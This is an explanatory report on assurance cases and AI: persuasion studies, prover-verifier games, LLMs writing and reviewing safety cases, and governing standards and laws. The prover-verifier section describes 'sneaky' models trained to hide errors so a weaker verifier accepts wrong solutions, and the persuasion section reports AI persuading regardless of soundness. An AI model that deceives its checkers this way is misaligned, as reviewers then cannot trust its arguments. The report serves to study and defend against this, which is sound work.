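Human critics may also accept a bad argument because it persuades them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system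 about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them trained against the AI system that had beaten them, and it still led by 4.1 points. AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

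Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead to the amount of information an AI system can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the trained debaters. They applied both limits at once, so the experiment can't show whether length or speed matters more.

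The AI systems argued for whichever proposal they were assigned, so their success didn't depend on having the better one. Similarly, a model that writes a convincing safety case for a pump would probably have written one even if the pump were dangerous. The less an argument's persuasiveness depends on its soundness, the less a reviewer learns from being persuaded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer is 80% confident that an argument is sound before reading it. If a human author's sound arguments convince reviewers 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% (a likelihood ratio of 3), being convinced should raise confidence to 92%. If a model's sound arguments convince them 95% of the time and unsound ones 90% (a ratio of about 1.06), confidence should rise only to 81%.

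Engineers who check documents for weeks may resist persuasion better than members of the public in a short chat about politics. They are more like the experiment's participants if they ask a chatbot to explain a safety case it has written and it immediately answers each objection with another 300 words. Reviewers can protect themselves by writing down beforehand what would change their minds, and by looking up the evidence themselves.

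### Training models to write checkable arguments

Developers can also try to train models to write arguments that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error.

In one experiment, researchers first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling good ones from bad.

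The researchers then set up a game between two models of the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A small one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind its training. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do. Each round has two stages:

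1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers, including sneaky ones.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier, and its solutions go into the next verifier's training.

The most successful reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role:

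- If *V*′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is *V*′.
- If *V*′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −*V*′.
- If *V*′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

The prover therefore always loses a point for an unconvincing solution, even if it is correct. The ideal result has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness, which here describes the verifier rather than an argument, means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but real models don't meet the proof's assumptions.

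To test legibility, they gave 75 people equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and collected nearly 16,000 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. People became faster and more accurate as training went on. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only for right answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool.

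The sneaky solutions show how a machine-written argument can hide an error among correct steps, where a reviewer may miss it. In one, Tom and Jerry share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution adds up the rooms correctly, explains why they must buy whole gallons and splits the bill evenly. But it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 when the answer is 2.875, so the two friends buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. In a pilot study with ten people, sneaky solutions from later rounds were harder to catch. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, though, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

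Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's approval. They trained it until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, and reaching that point usually took longer in successive rounds as the verifiers improved. A manufacturer that keeps regenerating a safety case until a reviewing model accepts it applies a milder form of the same pressure, because it selects for whatever the model accepts, including arguments the model accepts by mistake.

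The method doesn't transfer easily to assurance cases. A program can mark a school mathematics problem because the answer is known in advance, but nobody has a large collection of safety arguments with a reliable verdict on each. A 45-second judgement is also very different from a review of 500 pages. A more realistic use might be to train a sneaky prover on safety arguments and test reviewers on its output, since the experimenter would know that each argument contains a flaw.

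*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the finished solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver loses no accuracy because its training doesn't change, and the rewritten solutions looked more legible. The researchers left experiments with human readers for later. For a safety case, reviewers would also need to know that the translator hadn't changed the argument, because if it fixed a bad step without telling them, they would see a sound argument that the engineers never made.

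### Should a model write the case?

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA looked for "any science behind the buzz" after noticing growing interest in AI for certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, suggests in a roadmap that AI could generate the documents that support existing certification processes. According to *Much remains to be demonstrated before LLMs can be considered fit*, a ChatGPT summary of their report published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, they concluded that the case for using LLMs to produce or assess assurance arguments was still largely unproven. Their conclusion leaves open whether a good study would favour the models. In such a study, engineers and models could write cases for the same systems, and specialists could count the flaws in each without knowing who wrote it.

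Until then, a developer can judge each use by how much harm a mistake could do and who would notice it. If a model suggests ten hazards and nine are nonsense, the engineers lose an hour but may find a hazard they had missed. A mistake is more serious when the model writes the claim that the hazard list is complete, because it could reach a patient without anyone noticing. Converting an existing argument from prose into GSN falls in between, because mistakes can be caught if an engineer compares the two versions line by line.

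Saving engineers time may also make them less likely to find faults. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025), Robin Bloomfield notes that people may produce good cases either despite their struggle to write them or because of it. If the struggle is only drudgery, everyone benefits when a model removes it. But an engineer who spends a week failing to support SC1, the claim that the hazard list is complete, may discover the wrongly stored limit along the way, which an engineer who receives a finished paragraph about SC1 might miss. Bloomfield expects that developers who must now justify using AI will one day have to justify not using it. A developer who wants the benefits of both the struggle and the model could have the engineers write the argument first, then ask a model for its own version and investigate every difference.

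## Can language models review assurance cases?

Asking a language model to criticise a safety case seems less risky than asking it to write one. An invented test report can hide a danger, whereas an invented objection only wastes somebody's time. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a presentation to certification specialists, recommends using models as critics because their hallucinations then create false doubt rather than false confidence. But a model can also miss flaws, which creates false confidence if a developer treats a lack of objections as approval.

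### The 960 reviews

Yu and colleagues tested four LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or criticise a text. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1. Each reviewed four human-written cases, including one for an infusion pump, against the criteria for each of Kelly's four steps. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each five times, for a total of 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 960 reviews.

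The simplest prompt explained GSN, supplied the case as structured text and described the criterion. The second also told the model to name each issue, explain it and suggest a remedy. The third added another case and a person's review of it as an example.

One researcher rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three qualities. A review is informative if it explains concretely what is wrong, coherent if it is free of hallucinations, and useful if it would help the developer. The table averages the published ratings across the four criteria.

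| Model | Informativeness, fullest prompt | Coherence, fullest prompt | Usefulness, fullest prompt | Usefulness, simplest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

With the fullest prompt, the models described problems clearly, but the descriptions were only moderately useful. The descriptions scored high on informativeness partly because the prompt required a location, an explanation and a remedy for every issue. The models were least useful on expressive sufficiency, where they often criticized the case over documents that it cited but that they had not been given. Those comments don't help a developer who has the documents.

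All four models sometimes hallucinated, for example by citing elements that the case did not contain. The infusion-pump case had two claims labelled G3. The one about over-infusion had no support and the one about under-infusion had proper support, but Gemini reported that both lacked it. In one review GPT-4.1 found all five labels that the pump case used more than once, but no model did so reliably. Every model also overlooked some of the claims that the authors had left unsupported. A short conventional program would find these structural errors every time. Yu and colleagues knew about them beforehand, so the errors are the closest thing in the study to a test with known answers.

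Some objections were generic. In an assurance case for Baidu's self-driving software, DeepSeek-R1 objected that certain test logs might not support two claims if they did not comprehensively cover both design and operation. Yu and colleagues present this as an example of a defeater, but the model had not seen the logs, and almost the same objection could be made to any test log.

### How far the models agreed

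The models also scored the cases themselves, from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were between 2.5 and 3.75, which suggests broad agreement that the cases were mediocre. Yu and colleagues checked whether the models agreed on individual cases using Fleiss' kappa, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters.

Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that give an item the same score, averaged over all items. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the squared overall frequencies of the scores. Suppose four models give a case 3, 3, 3 and 2. Three of the six pairs agree, so the observed agreement for this case is 0.5. If half of all scores are 3, 30% are 2 and 20% are 4, the agreement expected by chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If observed agreement averaged 0.5 over all cases, kappa would be (0.5 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or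 about 0.19.

The study's twelve kappa values, one for each combination of criterion and prompt, range from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine are negative. The models therefore agreed about as often as they would by chance. A developer whose case gets a 2 from one model can't assume that another model would give it the same score.

The low values don't prove that the models scored at random. Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 2 and 3 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 5. And if the four cases were similar in quality, the models had little real difference to agree about. Adding an excellent case and a terrible one would have made the test more informative.

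A larger problem is that nobody knows how many flaws the four cases contain. Yu and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, or recall, the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports. They relied instead on one researcher's ratings, though a second researcher rated a sample to help set the guidelines. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested, so the ratings are a poor guide to what a model can do in late 2026. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help human reviewers but not replace them.

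### Asking for doubts

A developer can also ask a model for defeaters and leave the judgment to people. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed this because eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant doubt. Rohlinger and colleagues report that Gohar and others had preliminary success with the idea in 2024.

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used GPT-4 to generate defeaters for two industrial assurance cases. One covered a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beam. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the 171 defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

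Reviewers also checked whether each defeater specified what was wrong, where and why. According to Viger, about 52% specified all three, while about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. A weak example from the cruise-control case described the radar system's effectiveness as "uncertain" without naming a claim that this would affect. A better one identified the collider case's reliance on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous loss of the beam, and named the affected claim.

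About a quarter of the defeaters were useful and a twentieth were nonsense. The remaining 70%, roughly, made some sense, but the developers didn't confirm them. If an engineer needs five minutes for each defeater, reading all 171 takes about 14 hours and yields about 43 confirmed defeaters, or one every 20 minutes. That is little time for a safety-critical system, but the engineer has to keep reading carefully after a run of poor ones.

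In a separate study, eight practitioners used the method on assurance cases and added about 32% of the generated defeaters. Only people found about 23% of the defeaters, and only the model found about 30%. If both figures are shares of the same total, people and the model both found the other 47%. These duplicates saved no work, but the model is worth using because it found defeaters that people missed. Relying on it alone would have left out those that only people found. The practitioners found it especially useful as a check after their own first attempt.

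The results are encouraging, but some of Viger's collaborators work for Critical Systems Labs, whose assurance case tool, Socrates, now uses a language model to generate defeaters. The team did publish all 171 defeaters with its assessments, so outsiders can check them.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) asked the model 22 questions about the notation for eliminative argumentation. Two experts rated its answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), which the researchers compare to a grade of A. But most of the questions tested its knowledge of the notation, and none required it to find the flaws in a real case.

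The follow-up study, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, came closer to that. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues took nine fragments of real cases, eight of them from the collider, and withheld the 20 defeaters that people had written. They asked the model to write its own, and varied whether the prompt included an example or background information about the system. Two assessors rated how reasonable the model's defeaters were, and a program compared their meaning with that of the human ones.

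| Prompt | Reasonableness (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Similarity to human defeaters (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|
| No example, no background | 4.72 | 0.63 |
| Example only | 2.94 | 0.64 |
| Background only | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| Example and background | 3.89 | 0.60 |

A single example made the defeaters far more reasonable, but adding background to the example made them worse. The similarity scores for the first two prompts are almost equal, so a developer who compared prompts by similarity alone would have missed that the assessors found one set of defeaters close to unreasonable and the other moderately reasonable.

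Many of the human defeaters in this test are equipment failures, such as a magnet losing its power supply. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's concern that researchers have redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in logic. A model that lists ways for the infusion pump to break may improve the hazard analysis, but it may still never assess whether G2, G3 and G4 are enough to support G1.

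### Can software grade the doubts?

If a model can write hundreds of defeaters in minutes, sorting them takes longer than writing them. Rohlinger and colleagues therefore trained software to predict the scores two experts had given Viger and colleagues' defeaters. Each expert had scored the stated flaw and reason as 0 (missing or unusable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

BERT, an older and much smaller language model, turned the text of each defeater into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers trained a second program to predict the scores from these numbers and from the defeater's similarity to nearby parts of the assurance case. They trained it on 74 defeaters, almost all of which the experts had scored alike, and tested it on 92 others, chosen mainly because the experts had disagreed about them.

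They report an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the maximum:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figure is less impressive than it looks because it seems to count a prediction as right if it matches either expert. Neither expert gave any flaw or reason in the test set a 0, so whenever they disagreed, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, and any answer of 1 or 2 would match one of them. The software gave the top score to 40 of the 42 reasons from the cruise-control case. When the researchers compared it with one expert at a time, F1 was only 0.43 to 0.69.

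Rohlinger and colleagues also found that the software agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with each other. But they had chosen most of the test defeaters because the experts disagreed about them, which made this result easy to get. The software gives the same answer every time, which avoids disputes but doesn't make the answers right. It would be better to have such software predict whether a doubt led the developers to change the case or the system.

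### When one model checks another

A reviewing model is most valuable if it finds what the writing model missed. Suppose there are 100 hazards, the writer misses 10, and the reviewer can recognise 80 of the 100. If the hazards each model misses are unrelated, the reviewer should find about eight of the missing ten. But two models trained on similar text may miss the same hazards. If seven of the 20 hazards the reviewer can't recognise are among the writer's missing ten, it finds only three of those ten, although it still recognises 80% of all the hazards.

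Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap in the problems they miss, but doesn't remove it. The four models that Yu and colleagues tested came from three companies, and all of them overlooked some repeated labels and unsupported claims. They did so even though they disagreed about scores, so disagreement between models isn't evidence that they miss different problems.

A model reviewer may also favour text that resembles its own, because familiar phrasing can seem clear and correct. Yu and colleagues used only human-written cases, so their study can't show whether this happens. A developer could test for it by having a model review the same argument in its own wording and in an engineer's, then comparing the verdicts.

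The prompt can also change the verdict. When Yu and colleagues added step-by-step instructions to the simplest prompt, the average score became harsher in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and criterion. GPT-4.1's score for well-formedness went from 2.70 to 3.45 for the same cases. A manufacturer could therefore try several prompts and report the most favorable result. To prevent this, it could fix the model and the prompt before anyone writes the case, and keep the results of every run. Gohar and colleagues want the record of a doubt to include the background of whoever raised it, whether a person or a program. For a program, this should include the version and the prompt.

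All three problems arise when an AI developer asks its own model to review the company's safety assessment. The model may have the same faults that the assessment is supposed to detect, and the company decides what the model reads. A model given only the draft can criticise the reasoning, but it cannot detect that the company left out an unfavourable test. Readers of such a review need to know which documents and raw results the model could open, and whether the company published the model's comments unedited.

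### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

None of these studies measured how many real flaws a model finds or how often it objects to a sound argument, the two things a developer most needs to know. To measure both, an experimenter can take cases that experts have already examined and accepted, and plant flaws in some copies. The model reviews one copy at a time without being told whether it contains a flaw. An objection counts as a detection only if the model correctly identifies where the flaw is and why it is a flaw, because otherwise a model could score well by objecting to everything.

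For a corrected version of the pump argument, the altered copies might look like this:

| Change to the case | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|
| Two reports have the same label. | A comparison of labels, which ordinary software can do |
| The fault-injection report concerns an older software release. | A comparison of two distant parts of the case |
| The side-claim about combined hazards, SC2, is missing. | An understanding of what the step to G1 requires |
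| "Maximum" means the hospital's limit in one branch and the pump's mechanical limit in another. | Attention to meaning, since the word is the same |
| The hazard list omits wrongly stored drug limits. | Knowledge of how hospitals use pumps |
| The wording is new but the meaning is the same. | Nothing, so any new objection is a false alarm |

The experimenter should report each kind separately, because a high overall score could come mostly from duplicate labels.

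False alarms matter as much as detections. Suppose model A objects to 90% of flawed copies and 80% of sound ones, while model B correctly identifies the flaw in 60% of flawed copies and objects to 10% of sound ones. A objects to more of the flawed copies, but its objections are weak evidence of a flaw because it objects to sound copies almost as often. An objection from B is six times as likely if the copy is flawed. Neither model's approval is strong evidence that a case is sound. If half of all cases are flawed, about 33% of those A passes are flawed, as are about 31% of those B passes.

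A test of how well a model finds flaws in assurance cases needs to include many flaws. If a model finds 16 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Running the model five times on the same 20 flaws shows how much its answers vary, but doesn't make the sample representative of other flaws. The cases should also be unpublished, so that the model can't have seen them in training.

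Planted flaws may be easier to spot than the ones engineers make by accident, so it would help to copy some from real cases. The "sound" cases may also contain mistakes that the experts overlooked. Someone should therefore check each apparent false alarm before counting it against the model, and correct the case if the model was right.

Human reviewers should take the same test, because a model that finds 60% of the flaws may be doing well if engineers find only 40%. A developer deciding whether to buy the tool also needs to compare engineers who review the cases with the model's help against engineers who spend the same total time reviewing without it. If the second group finds as many flaws, reading the model's objections would be no better a use of time than reading the case.

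## Which standards and laws govern assurance cases, their review and audits?

No single law governs assurance cases. Standards bodies define what a case contains, customers and vehicle regulators decide when a manufacturer must write one, and auditing standards limit what an outside party may conclude about it. New AI laws mostly require frameworks and reports, which can contain much of an assurance case's reasoning without its structure.

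### Standards for the form of a case

The international standard for assurance cases is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), usually known by its number, 15026-2. It defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that provides "a convincing and sound argument" for a claim. The standard counts an argument as sound only if its conclusion follows necessarily from its premises and every premise is true.

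The standard places no requirements on the quality of a case's contents, according to its introduction. It covers the terminology and structure of a case, so it leaves the choice of reviewer to others.

One of the standard's example claims, "All hazards are considered appropriately managed by safety panel," needs care because it is true whenever the panel holds that opinion, even if the opinion is wrong. A manufacturer that used it as a top claim could prove it with meeting minutes that record the panel's opinion.

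The rules on structure are still useful to a reviewer. Each item of evidence has four fields, which the pump's fault-injection test would fill like this:

| Field | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|
| The artefact | Report of a fault-injection test with 500 faults |
| Scope of applicability | Software release 3.1 |
| Uncertainty | Competence of the test engineers, accuracy of their instruments |
| Assumptions | The injected faults resemble those that occur in use. |

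Anyone who compared the completed second field with the context of the case would notice that the hospital's pump runs release 3.2. The standard also requires a mechanism to help ensure that each identifier has one unambiguous meaning, which should prevent two reports from sharing the label Sn2.

ISO/IEC/IEEE advise authors to organise bulky evidence so that the people who review or use it can understand it. They add that a case written for developers may differ from one written for regulators, even if both concern the same system.

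SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (version 3, May 2021) gives more practical help with wording. The standard calls for one claim in each box and a precise, verifiable definition for words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "timely". Its example of an ambiguous claim is "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", which has at least five correct readings because the subject could be the software's requirements, the system's requirements or the work of developing them, among other things. Under the standard, authors who cannot convince themselves of a claim because the evidence is incomplete or concerns another version of the system should admit this and narrow the claim.

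The third document is mainly for makers of software tools. Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, defines how to represent a case as data, so that a supplier, a customer and a regulator can exchange it. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is the current version for compliance, and version 2.4 has been in beta since September 2026. SACM has five compliance points, including one for argumentation and one for terminology. The requirement at the argumentation point applies to software, so a supplier that advertises a "SACM-compliant" tool is not claiming that the arguments stored in it are good.

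### A case required by contract

In British defence, contracts impose the duty to write a safety case. The current terms are in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Part 1 of Defence Standard 00-056. The ministry changed every "should" to "shall" in this issue to avoid disputes over what a contractor had agreed to do. Each contract can still leave out requirements that conflict with other regulations or do not apply.

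The standard requires the contractor to demonstrate that the case's arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy" and to justify its methods of analysis. The evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one item does not compromise the whole argument. The contractor must also do engineering work capable of detecting counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. A pump maker that only repeated tests its pump had already passed would not meet this last requirement.

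The standard also directs different documents to different readers. The safety case report is for the people accountable for buying the system, a safety summary is for those who integrate or operate it, and a "command summary" is for those accountable for the system in service. The ministry recommends a single safety case where possible because this can reduce complexity, but warns that a single case can grow too large to understand. The clauses on cases and reports include no test of whether readers understand the documents.

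Unless the contract provides for delivery of the safety case, the contractor may keep it and give those readers only reports drawn from it. A report has to contain enough information for a reader, in principle, to trace the complete case or any counter-evidence, but in practice someone at the ministry has to ask for that material.

Two kinds of auditor may then be involved. The contractor appoints a contractor safety auditor, who checks whether the contractor has carried out its safety management plan. This auditor must be independent of the areas under audit. The ministry appoints an independent safety auditor, who can also assess the quality of the plan itself. The contractor must give the independent safety auditor reasonable access to the safety information and tell the ministry early about unavoidable restrictions on access, such as another country's export controls.

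But the standard gives an independent auditor that access "if one is appointed", so a project can go ahead with only the contractor's auditor.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Auditor Services* (2016) advises project teams on choosing an auditor, setting the scope of the work and assessing what the auditor produces. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, which is a good reason to assess auditors' work.

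### Degrees of independence in the car industry

ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires manufacturers to produce a safety case (Matsuno and Yamamoto, 2013, *An implementation of GSN community standard*). The 2018 edition also requires "confirmation reviews" of important documents, including the safety case. The reviewer judges whether a document provides sufficient and convincing evidence of its contribution to safety.

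The standard divides hazards into four risk classes, from A to D, and generally demands more independence from the reviewer as the risk rises. It defines four degrees:

| Degree | Who may carry out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | The review is optional, but if it takes place, somebody other than the author must do it. |
| I1 | Somebody other than the author must do it. |
| I2 | The reviewer must come from outside the author's team and have a different immediate superior. |
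| I3 | The reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. |

Under ISO 26262, a safety case in class D, the highest, needs a reviewer with I3 independence. This protects the reviewer from pressure by the author's manager and by a manager whose launch date depends on the verdict. A carmaker can satisfy I3 with its own staff, though they all work for an organisation that wants to sell the car. The standard also recommends that documents be easy for their intended users to understand.

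UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, relies more heavily on the safety case. Its third edition dates from 2023. The developer must argue that the product is acceptably safe, but the standard sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark. It lists many topics that the argument has to address or justify leaving out, and lets the developer choose the notation. An independent assessor must then check the case, but doesn't have to come from an outside certification company.

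Such lists help reviewers notice missing hazards, the flaw they find hardest to see. If a similar list for infusion pumps had included wrongly stored drug limits, the manufacturer would have had to address that hazard or give a reason for leaving it out. The lists can only contain hazards that somebody has already thought of, so they help less with a new kind of product.

Neither standard explains how to argue that a neural network will recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI components in road vehicles and is used alongside ISO 26262. It covers the assurance argument for such a component, including evidence about its training and test data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less consensus than a full international standard.

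### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations voted for the first international rules on fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two sets because countries belong to two different agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998.

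Announcements that the UN has "adopted" the rules refer to this vote. The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. It becomes law in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and a country that objects is not bound by it. The version under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has to go through each country's own rule-making process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote.

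Under both versions, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which the relevant authority can review. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation also called for periodic independent audits, internal and external.

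In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Fixed tests would suit these vehicles badly because no list of tests could cover every situation on the road. But two authorities may disagree about whether an argument is convincing, whereas a test gives much the same result in any laboratory.

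A thorough review matters more under the 1958 agreement, because countries that join it recognise one another's approvals. At a session in January 2026, a Swiss delegate asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that it applied only to those that grant one. A superficial review by one authority could therefore put a dangerous vehicle on the roads of several countries.

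Officials are writing a guide to interpreting the rules and judging the evidence, to make reviews more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that still needed restructuring before a September session. The working group plans to discuss the safety-case provisions at a meeting in The Hague, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for 7–11 December 2026. It plans to finish its proposed amendments by January 2029.

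The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain criteria for assessing whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. They also contain criteria for judging validation results, particularly those from simulations.

### What auditing standards add

ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, extends accountants' approach to assurance beyond past financial statements. An auditor could use it to examine a company's statement about safety. The standard distinguishes two levels of assurance, which differ in how much a reader may rely on the auditor's conclusion.

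| Level | How much work the auditor does | Form of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Enough to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | "In our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | Less, so that a greater risk of a wrong conclusion remains | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." |

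Readers can easily mistake limited assurance for confirmation that nothing is wrong. Its value depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked, because an auditor who reads nothing will find no problems. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to summarise the work behind the conclusion. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, and neither level is a number that a reviewer could use to calculate confidence.

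At both levels the evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. The 500 faults injected into release 3.1 of the pump might be sufficient in number, but they are not appropriate evidence about release 3.2, and injecting another 5,000 into release 3.1 would not change that.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026) sets similar principles for defence safety audits. Evidence should be verifiable and come from appropriate sampling. Auditors should be independent of the activity they audit "whenever possible", and always free from bias and conflicts of interest.

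Sampling is necessary in a large organisation, but it limits what an audit can find. Suppose a pump maker has 400 test records, its engineers broke the procedure in 20 of them, and the auditor picks 20 records at random. There is about a 35% chance that all 20 are clean, in which case the auditor could truthfully report no exceptions. A reader of the audit report needs to know the sample size and whether the auditor or the company chose the sample.

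### Why a certified management system is not a certified model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI. It requires the company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself, and have its managers review the results. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such companies, including the competence of their auditors.

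The certificate applies to the organisation. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records to check that the procedures exist and that people follow them. They do not have to test whether a particular model gives dangerous advice or can escape its controls, and the standard sets no threshold that a model must meet. The organisation also decides which of its activities the certificate covers and how much risk it will tolerate.

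Suppose a developer's procedure requires a risk assessment before every release. Its staff find that a new model gives dangerous medical advice in 5% of conversations, record the figure, and have a director sign to accept the risk. They have followed the procedure, so an auditor who samples the file may find nothing wrong. A hospital would be wrong to treat the certificate as approval of the model. The certificate may also be older than the model, since a developer can release several models between audits.

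A good management system still makes other evidence more believable. If engineers keep accurate records and cannot quietly delete a failed test, a reviewer has more reason to trust their reports. In an assurance case, the management system's certificate could support a claim about how the developer produced its evidence, but a claim that the model is safe would need evidence about the model. The UN driving rules avoid confusing these two claims by requiring both a safety management system and a safety case.

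### AI laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Developers can choose to show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign the code must write a safety framework and send a report on each such model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

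The code's model report is closer to an assurance case than anything in the American laws described here. The developer must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, which are in effect possible defeaters. The code does not require a diagram or an explicit argument step, so the AI Office may have to work out the reasoning from the text.

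For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. Five are enough for a reader to see what kind of questions the model faced and whether the grading made sense, but too few to estimate well how often the model misbehaves. If a model misbehaved in 10% of its answers, five random samples would include no misbehaviour about 59% of the time.

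The code also requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The AI Office, not these evaluators, judges whether the report's argument is coherent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

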